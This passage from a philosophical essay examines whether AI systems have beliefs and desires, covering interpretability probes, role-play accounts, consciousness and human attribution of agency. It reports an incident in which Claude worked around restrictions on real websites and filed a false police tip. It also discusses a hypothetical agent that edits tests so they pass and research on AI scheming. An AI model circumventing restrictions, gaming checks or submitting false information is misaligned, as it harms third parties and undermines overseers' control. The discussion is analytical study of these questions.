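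Chalmers's thought log is part of a programme he sets out in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Most research on the insides of models looks for features, such as a pattern that appears whenever the text mentions the Golden Gate Bridge. Chalmers wants researchers to find attitudes towards whole propositions, because we can find that a system represents the bridge without learning whether it believes the bridge is open, hopes it is or is only considering the possibility. Probes can at best supply single entries for the log, each about a question a researcher thought to ask.

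Tools that translate internal activity directly into English sentences come closer to a log. In December 2026, Jack Lindsey wrote in Anthropic's *Interpretability team priorities update* that such translation was proving tractable, although a complete account of a model's mechanisms had proved difficult. Anthropic already bases some of its monitoring on these tools but says they aren't reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. A fluent translation, like a probe, may match only part of what is going on. And because these tools can output only English, they will give an English sentence even for a state whose content no English sentence expresses. Researchers can check a sentence by altering the state and seeing whether the system stops acting as if it believed or wanted what the sentence describes.

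### Whose desires would they be?

Even if an AI system contains something that has desires, that thing might not be the system itself. Murray Shanahan, Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds suggested in *Role Play with Large Language Models* (2023) that we think of a chatbot as playing a character. A model trained on human writing can continue a conversation as a helpful assistant, a pirate or a murderer. On this view, when the assistant says it wants to help, the wish belongs to the character rather than the model, just as Macbeth's ambition doesn't belong to the actor.

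The comparison to an actor works well when a model writes a story, but less well when it works as a coding agent. An actor playing Macbeth doesn't kill Duncan, but a model that plays a ruthless programmer and has access to the files actually rewrites the test. An actor's life outside the play also shows us what he wants when he isn't acting. To draw the same contrast for a language model, we would need to find something it wants in every role.

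Gilg and colleagues prompted Gemma to take on other characters, including an evil one, and read its activity with a probe they had trained on the ordinary assistant. The probe scored harmless tasks well above harmful ones for the assistant, but scored harmful tasks higher for the evil character. A second probe, which read a separate program's record of the conversation's content, didn't reverse its ranking, so the wording alone probably doesn't explain the change. Adding the first probe's pattern to Gemma's activity also shifted the choices of all six other characters they tested. The characters therefore seem to share some of the mechanisms behind preference but use them differently.

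How much the characters share is uncertain. The assistant's probe predicted the evil character's values with a correlation of only 0.24, which accounts for about 6 per cent of the variation. That is still better than one would expect from the two characters' values, which correlated at −0.15. Gilg and colleagues also found that the probes didn't carry over at all between the ordinary Qwen model and a version that training had made sadistic. They found no clear sign of preferences that stay the same in every role, so their results don't show a single agent behind the roles, though they don't rule one out.

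A defender of the role-play view can take this as confirmation that only characters have wants, and characters aren't real. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini offer a test for when lifelike behaviour should be attributed to someone else. A marionette might move exactly as a person would, but we don't credit it with beliefs, because the puppeteer's thoughts about each movement explain that movement. The same goes for characters whose author works out what each would do next.

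Applying this test to a chatbot raises a problem for the role-play view. If the underlying model has thoughts about what the assistant should do next, the assistant is a marionette, but the model is a puppeteer with beliefs and aims of its own. If the model has no such thoughts, there is no puppeteer, and this reason for denying beliefs to the assistant disappears. Either way, the role-play view raises the question of which thing has beliefs and desires, but doesn't show that nothing does. It does give us reason to specify which thing we mean, since the same model can run thousands of conversations at once in different roles, and a desire that exists in one of them needn't exist in the others.

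In *What Does ChatGPT Want?*, Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman take an interpretationist approach, which compares hypotheses about a system's aims by how well each makes sense of its behaviour. The hypothesis that a chatbot wants to predict the next word fits the first stage of training, but is little help in predicting that it will refuse to explain how to make a bomb. The hypothesis that it wants to give helpful, honest and harmless answers predicts this refusal and much else. The hypothesis that it wants to play a helpful assistant predicts nearly the same behaviour, and differs only when someone asks the chatbot to play another role. If it readily becomes harmful in the new role, the hypothesis that it wants to be helpful, honest and harmless was at best true of the assistant role.

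Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini doubt that a bare language model has stable enough desires to count as an agent. They think the case is much better for *language agents*, which combine a model with files that record observations, plans and goals. In one simulated village, such an agent had the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party. It invited the other characters and asked what they would like to do, and their answers shaped the party. They argue that language agents should satisfy representationalists too, because the files contain English sentences that have definite meanings and help cause what the agent does, and so serve as its language of thought.

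If the goal of holding a party is stored as a sentence in a file, whether anything wants the party still depends on what the model does with that sentence. The sentence affects what happens only when the model reads it, just as a shopping list affects what someone buys only if he reads it and cares about having food in the house. The file does keep the goal stable over time, which a model on its own may be unable to do.

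### Chimpanzees and websites

In the late 1960s and 1970s, several groups of researchers tried to teach sign language to apes. A chimpanzee called Washoe, on seeing a swan, signed "water" and "bird". She might have been inventing a name for the swan, as many people thought, or she might have signed "water" because there was water and then "bird" because there was a bird. The psychologist Herbert Terrace and his colleagues reviewed films of their own chimpanzee, Nim, and found that many of his signs copied what his teacher had just signed.

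Christopher Summerfield and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from a Chimp*, warn that research on whether AI systems scheme, meaning covertly pursue aims their developers didn't intend, is repeating these mistakes. They criticise researchers for attributing human traits too readily, relying too much on anecdotes, and lacking a clear theory of what would count as scheming. The swan shows the problem with anecdotes, because nobody had recorded how often Washoe made two unrelated signs in a row, so nobody could say how surprising the combination was.

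Recent incidents show how hard the warning is to follow. In October 2026, Anthropic reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that its model Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. In most cases, Claude met a restriction and worked around it instead of stopping. In one case from July, which *Fortune* also covered, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for its internal evaluations.

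The report is evidence that Claude did things nobody had asked for, and that a restriction often failed to stop it. All three descriptions of the test-editing agent remain possible. Claude may have wanted to finish its task and treated the restriction as an obstacle. It may have misunderstood, for example by mistaking a real website for part of the test. Or training that rewarded finished tasks may have left it with a habit of trying something else whenever one approach fails.

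As with the locked test file, the first description gains support if the workarounds suited the obstacles and if Claude stopped trying once it got the result another way. We would also need to know how often Claude stopped when it met a restriction, because a collection of incidents leaves those cases out.

The police tip was false, but it was a lie only if Claude believed it was untrue and intended somebody to believe it. If Claude thought it was filling in a practice form, it would not have had that intention. The incident is no less serious for the police, who have to deal with the tip in either case.

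### Must a system be conscious to want anything?

Some philosophers would say that this evidence can't settle the question because it leaves out consciousness. Kenneth Himma argued in *Artificial Agency, Consciousness, and the Criteria for Moral Agency* (2009) that every condition for being a moral agent presupposes consciousness. His conclusion is about moral agency, but one of the conditions is the ability to choose freely, so his argument also implies that a system without consciousness can't choose freely. Searle went further and held that a mental state can be about something only if it is conscious or could become so. A sleeping woman still believes that Paris is in France, because she could bring the belief to mind. On this view, a machine in which nothing could ever be conscious has no beliefs or desires, however coherent its choices are.

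Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini reply that few theories of belief or desire require consciousness, and that they are right not to. If aliens visited us, we could discover that they had beliefs and desires while still wondering whether their minds had the right structure for conscious experience. Searle can answer that we would be assuming they were conscious. But scientists who came to doubt that the aliens were conscious would be unlikely to stop describing them as having desires, such as wanting to land.

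Desire may seem to require feeling more than belief does. One theory holds that to want something to be true is to be disposed to take pleasure in its seeming true. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini object that someone could act purely from duty, without pleasure, and still want to do what is right.

The philosopher Warren Quinn gave a better example for the other side. He imagined being in a strange state that disposes him to turn on any radio he sees is off, though he doesn't enjoy the sound and sees nothing good in it. Saying that he *wants* the radios on is odd, although he behaves just as we would expect if he did. The philosopher Chris Heathwood therefore distinguishes being disposed to get something from being genuinely attracted to it.

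Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini suggest that whether an agent is attracted to an action may depend on how its disposition to act arises. On this view, an agent is attracted to an action when it reasons to that action from its basic goals, but not when the action comes from habit or addiction. Attraction then requires no feeling. This explains how someone can be attracted to a means, but it doesn't explain attraction to the basic goals themselves, and turning on radios might be a basic goal. Someone could therefore still argue that feeling makes the difference.

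We can adapt another argument, originally about wellbeing, to the objection that beliefs and desires require consciousness. Imagine a being that behaves exactly like a person but has no experiences, then give it a single unchanging experience of a white field. If its states weren't desires before, the white field wouldn't make them desires. So consciousness as such can't be what matters, and the objector has to say which experiences matter and what they add. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel's moderate answer is that experience is one of several things that typical beliefs involve. A machine with the right behaviour and reasoning but no experience would then be a borderline believer, which fits a graded account.

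If Searle is right, two systems could respond to the same reasons in the same ways, yet only one of them would be acting. That position is coherent, but no experiment on the systems' choices or internal activity could support it or count against it.

### Changing a belief and a desire separately

A more promising experiment would combine the two kinds of probe. On the standard theory, a belief and a desire produce an action together, and neither is enough by itself. Most studies so far have looked at one or the other. Suppose engineers found one internal state in the test-editing agent that tracks whether anyone will rely on the test result, and another that tracks how good it is for the test to pass. They could raise or lower each separately and count how often the agent edits the test. If the two states are a belief and a desire, the results should look like this:

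| | "Someone will rely on the result" | "Nobody will look at the result" |
|---|---|---|
| Passing has a high value | Edits the test | Rarely edits it |
| Passing has a low value | Rarely edits it | Rarely edits it |

If the agent has only a habit, it should edit the test about equally often in all four cases. If each state triggers the editing separately, changing one should have about the same effect whether or not the engineers change the other.

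The engineers could then repeat the experiment after telling the agent to act as a careful examiner or a reckless beginner. If the same two states worked together in every role, it would be harder to say that the wants belonged only to the characters. The engineers should also test kinds of task they didn't use to find the states. Otherwise their results may not carry over to new cases, as happened with the probe that failed on sentences containing "not".

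The pattern in the table would be good evidence that the system is an agent in Davidson's original sense, acting because of what it believes and wants. Dennett would need only the behaviour, as long as the pattern held widely enough. Barandiaran would still say that the system has nothing of its own to lose. Brandom would ask how it responds when the developer finds the edited test and asks for an explanation. The engineers can't find that out by adjusting either state.

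## Whether human judgement is a reliable guide to agency

Most people who have to decide whether a system is an agent cannot adjust its internal states, so they watch it or talk to it and form an impression. Views that tie agency to human interpretation depend on these impressions being reliable, and on the evidential reading we have no other way of finding agents. Psychologists have studied such impressions since the 1940s, but mostly to learn what produces them rather than how often they are right.

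### Two triangles and a disc

Heider and Simmel (1944), in *An Experimental Study of Apparent Behavior*, showed three groups of women students a film of about two and a half minutes. In it, a large triangle, a small triangle and a disc, all cut from cardboard, move around a rectangle with a flap that opens like a door.

| Group | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 34 women | Write down what happened | 33 described living beings, and 19 told a connected story |
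| 36 women | Treat the shapes as people and answer questions about them | 35 described the large triangle as aggressive or bad-tempered, and 33 said the disc went into the "house" for safety |
| 44 women | Answer some of the same questions after seeing the film backwards | All but two saw human actions, but their stories varied much more |

Only the first group's answers show what people see without prompting, because the other groups were asked what kind of person each shape was. Only one woman in the first group described the shapes almost entirely in geometric terms, and even she called the large triangle "he" towards the end.

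It is false to say of a piece of cardboard that "he is angry". But the film-makers had moved the cardboard between exposures to make scenes in which one shape fights or chases another, so the women may have been recovering a plot that the film-makers put there, as an audience does with puppets. *Perception in dynamic scenes* describes cartoons with no such plot, in which a computer moved between three and nine shapes by simple rules. Ten people wrote short stories about each cartoon, and other people judged whether a story belonged to the cartoon they had just seen. The judges did markedly worse when there were more than three shapes. This suggests that the stories about three shapes captured something about the movement, even though nobody had scripted it. An observer can therefore describe a pattern in something's behaviour accurately and still be wrong that there is a mind behind it.

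### Efficiency or resemblance?

People who identify agents by their resemblance to humans will probably miss agents that are unlike humans. They have a better chance of finding these if they look for efficient action, because any agent might act efficiently.

Gergely, Nádasdy and colleagues (1995), in *Taking the intentional stance at 12 months of age*, tested whether infants see a moving ball as having a goal, using the fact that infants tend to look longer at things they don't expect. They repeatedly showed the infants an animation in which a ball jumped over a barrier to reach another ball. They then removed the barrier and showed two new scenes, one in which the ball went straight across and one in which it jumped as before. The infants looked longer at the jump, as if they had expected the ball to take the shortest way to its goal. If they had learned only how the ball moved, the straight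 path should have surprised them more. In a control study, the barrier stood behind the ball from the start, so the jump never served any purpose, and the infants' looking times gave no sign that they had seen a goal.

In *Teleological and referential understanding of action in infancy*, Csibra (2003), one of the researchers, reports the same result for nine-month-olds and considers two explanations. Infants may learn how humans move and then project human qualities onto anything that moves similarly. Or some movements may look goal-directed whatever makes them, and infants need little experience of people to see this. Csibra defends the second explanation, and a study described in *Infants' Understanding of Object-Directed Action* supports him. Infants of six to eight months looked longer at an inefficient reach than at one that no human body could perform, such as an arm snaking around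 an obstacle. They seem to have cared more about efficiency than about whether the movement was human.

Infants also allow for an agent's circumstances. Csibra describes an experiment in which 14-month-olds watched a woman switch on a light by touching it with her forehead. When her hands were free, most infants later copied her. When she was using her hands to hold a blanket around her shoulders, only a minority did. The others presumably saw that she had used her head only because her hands were occupied.

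Taking efficient means to an end is a standard of reason, but it is an imperfect sign of agency. Water takes an efficient route around a stone and downhill without aiming at anything. The infants could also see the ball's goal and the barrier in its way, whereas someone watching a system that tries to make the world less "gloobish" can see neither the goal nor the obstacles, so an efficient path might look like aimless wandering.

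People may also recognise a goal without attributing a mind. *Teleological origins of mentalistic action explanations* (1998) contrasts two answers to why the chicken crossed the road: "To get to the other side" and "It wanted to be on the other side." Only the second mentions a mental state. Despite the title of the 1995 paper, Csibra thinks infants in their first year can manage with explanations of the first kind. Such explanations are enough to identify an agent on a broad account of agency, but not on Davidson's.

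### Robots and chatbots

In *Do We Adopt the Intentional Stance Toward Humanoid Robots?*, Marchesi, Ghiglino and colleagues (2019) showed 34 picture stories about a robot called iCub to 106 Italian speakers. Each story came with two explanations of what the robot did, one mechanical (such as calibration) and one mental (such as curiosity). Participants moved a slider between them, from 0 (wholly mechanical) to 100 (wholly mental).

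The average was 40.73, so people leaned slightly towards mechanical explanations. The averages for individual stories ran from about 10 to 78, and nine of the 34 were above the midpoint. Among the 89 people unfamiliar with robots, 62 leaned towards mechanical explanations overall and 27 towards mental ones.

Marchesi and colleagues emphasise that the average was well above 0. But an average above 0 is easy to reach, because anyone who ever moved the slider away from the mechanical end would raise it. A comparison with a human actor would be more useful. The researchers tried to design one, but people found it strange to explain a human's movements mechanically and began to see the actor as robotic.

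With chatbots, researchers have more often asked about consciousness. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) explain in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* that psychologists usually separate two things people see in a mind: agency, which includes planning and self-control, and experience, such as pain or pleasure. Much of the survey evidence concerns experience. According to *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Colombatto and Fleming found in 2024 that 67 per cent of 300 US residents attributed some consciousness to ChatGPT. In May 2026, Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center (2026) surveyed 1,000 Americans who use AI for emotional or social purposes. Forty-three per cent agreed that AI understands them as a person, and 36 per cent agreed that it cares about their well-being. Such users make up 27 per cent of American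 adults online, so these figures don't describe the public as a whole.

Blame is closer to agency. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, asked 199 Americans to act as jurors in cases where generative AI had contributed to some harm, such as a fake kidnapping. The jurors divided the fault among the victim, the company that deployed the system, its user and the system itself, and 36 per cent of them gave the system a share. They then learned that an AI system isn't a legal person and can't bear fault, and divided the fault again. Some of the system's share moved to the victim or the user in between 27 and 73 per cent of the cases where a juror had blamed the system, depending on how one counts. The jurors who blamed the system may have thought that it acted badly, or they may have blamed it as a driver blames faulty brakes.

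People also seem to use a different cue when a system can talk. *AI models as consciousness attributors* describes an earlier survey, which found that people's impressions of consciousness in a chatbot depended less on how much it seemed to know than on whether it reflected on itself and expressed emotion. This cue looks much more like resemblance to humans than efficiency. It is also a poor cue, because a program trained on human writing will produce such remarks whether or not it actually reflects on itself or feels anything.

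### Attributing a desire and believing in it

People can describe something in mental terms without believing that it has mental states. The women who watched Heider and Simmel's film probably didn't believe that cardboard shapes could be angry. Heider and Simmel themselves wrote that the triangles "fight" because a purely geometrical description would have been too complicated. Someone who says that a robot wants a cup may believe that it does, but she may also be talking loosely about its program, playing along with a story, or using a handy phrase without any opinion on whether the robot wants anything.

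One could object that sincerely attributing a desire to something includes believing that it has one. In that case, people who are only playing along aren't really attributing desires, and researchers still have to identify them.

Peters (2026), in *Are Attributions of Consciousness to AI Chatbots Epistemically Innocent?*, lists ten attitudes that might lie behind the statement that a chatbot is conscious, from pretence to delusion. The company behind the companion app Replika, for example, has advertised it as an "empathetic friend" while stating on a help page that it isn't sentient. Survey respondents might give the same answer because they think the researchers expect it, because they want to show loyalty to an online community, or because they treat the chatbot as conscious just in case it is.

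Participants in *Who's Sorry Now* (2025) gave chatbots moderate ratings for abilities such as planning, pursuing goals and self-restraint, but when asked to explain, most described chatbots as machines or programs. A systematic review cited in *The Embodied Hijack* similarly found that users attribute beliefs and goals to systems that they admit have none.

Experiments of this kind can show what prompts people to use mental language. To find out whether people believe what they say, researchers would have to test whether they reason from it and whether contrary evidence changes their minds. Even people's predictions may not reveal what they believe. Someone who believes that the test-editing agent wants the test to pass and someone who only finds it useful to talk that way will both expect it to look for another way when the file is locked. They might still disagree about whether switching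 it off would frustrate anybody.

On Dennett's view, this matters less than it seems, because whether a desire is real depends on how well attributing it predicts behaviour, not on what the person making the prediction believes.

### Finding minds that aren't there

Anthropomorphism is attributing human qualities to things that aren't human, and it becomes an error when the thing lacks those qualities. A standard example is ELIZA, a chatbot that Joseph Weizenbaum built in the 1960s. It used simple rules to produce its replies, often turning the user's own words into a question, yet people thought it understood them.

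One explanation is that this kind of error did our ancestors little harm. Freire and colleagues describe the psychologist Justin Barrett's idea that people have an overactive mechanism for detecting agents, because mistaking a bush for a predator is much less dangerous than the reverse. Suppose being caught is 1,000 times as harmful as running away. It is then better to run whenever the chance of a predator is above one in a thousand. Someone who follows this policy may be wrong nearly every time she runs and still do better than a more careful observer. The explanation is speculative, but it shows how a habit of judgement can be useful without being accurate.

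Expertise doesn't remove the tendency to anthropomorphise. *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research* (Ibrahim and Cheng, 2025) examined hundreds of thousands of research articles and found that human-like terms for language models are common and increasingly so. But a researcher who writes that a model "thinks" may be using shorthand, so the count alone doesn't show how many researchers are mistaken.

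### Missing what is there

Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, discuss the opposite error of holding a system to human standards without good reason. They begin by distinguishing competence from performance. A student who cheats performs well without knowing the subject, and an anxious student may know it and still fail. Researchers apply this distinction to both successes and failures in people, but with language models they mostly use it to discount successes.

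*Auxiliary oversight* is the mistake of assuming that a failure shows a lack of competence when something else may have caused it. In one comparison, people did better than language models at matching verbs to distant subjects in complicated sentences. But only the people had received instructions, practice and feedback. When another researcher gave the models a few examples first, they did as well as people or better.

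People can make the same mistake about agency. A developer tells the test-editing agent that nobody will look at the test results, sees it edit the test anyway, and concludes that it has only a habit. But her message may no longer have been in the text the model could read, or the system may have lacked permission to change the faulty program. She can check by repeating the message and granting the permission. She needs to do so because otherwise she could excuse any failure this way.

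*Mechanistic chauvinism* is discounting a system's success because the system achieved it in a non-human way. Millière and Rathkopf imagine a model that has learned a general method of addition different from ours. It can add, because its method works for new numbers. A model that looked up every answer in a table of memorised sums would not be competent, because it couldn't go beyond the table. A system's method therefore matters because of how widely it applies, not how closely it resembles ours.

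One might reply that we can only compare machines with humans, because humans are the only undisputed example of thinking with language. Millière and Rathkopf agree that we have to start from the human case, but they think we should use it as a guide to what to look for and be ready to revise that guide.

### What this means for the two readings

Anthropomorphism is compatible with the evidential reading, which doesn't imply that everything we can interpret is an agent, but it makes a first impression weak evidence of agency. Of the women who simply described the film, 97 per cent saw living beings. If 99 per cent would see one when watching a real person, seeing a living being would multiply the odds that one is there by only 0.99 ÷ 0.97, or about 1.02. We learn more by changing the situation, as Gergely and colleagues did when they removed the barrier.

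The plausibility of the evidential reading depends on which human norms it refers to. If they include likeness to human psychology, the infant studies count against it, since even babies can recognise a goal in the movements of a ball. Millière and Rathkopf's examples also show that people can recognise an ability that works in a non-human way. If the norms are only standards of reason, the reading is more plausible, because observers in these studies recognised goals and abilities by efficiency or success. But the experimenters chose goals and tasks that humans could recognise, so we can't infer from their results how many agents with stranger goals we would miss.

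None of this decides whether the constitutive reading is true. Its defenders can say that agency depends on what an interpreter with all the evidence would conclude, not on what students write after watching a short film, and that both kinds of error are departures from that interpreter's verdict. Their opponents will say that the errors are departures from a fact that doesn't depend on interpretation. Even perfect human judgement wouldn't settle the matter, because people could identify every agent correctly without their judgement being what makes those things agents. Researchers also need an account of what agency is before they can mark an answer about the test-editing agent as right or wrong.

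The results do weaken the cruder view that something is an agent just if people actually see it as one. Marchesi and colleagues' participants split 62 to 27 over the same photographs of the same robot.
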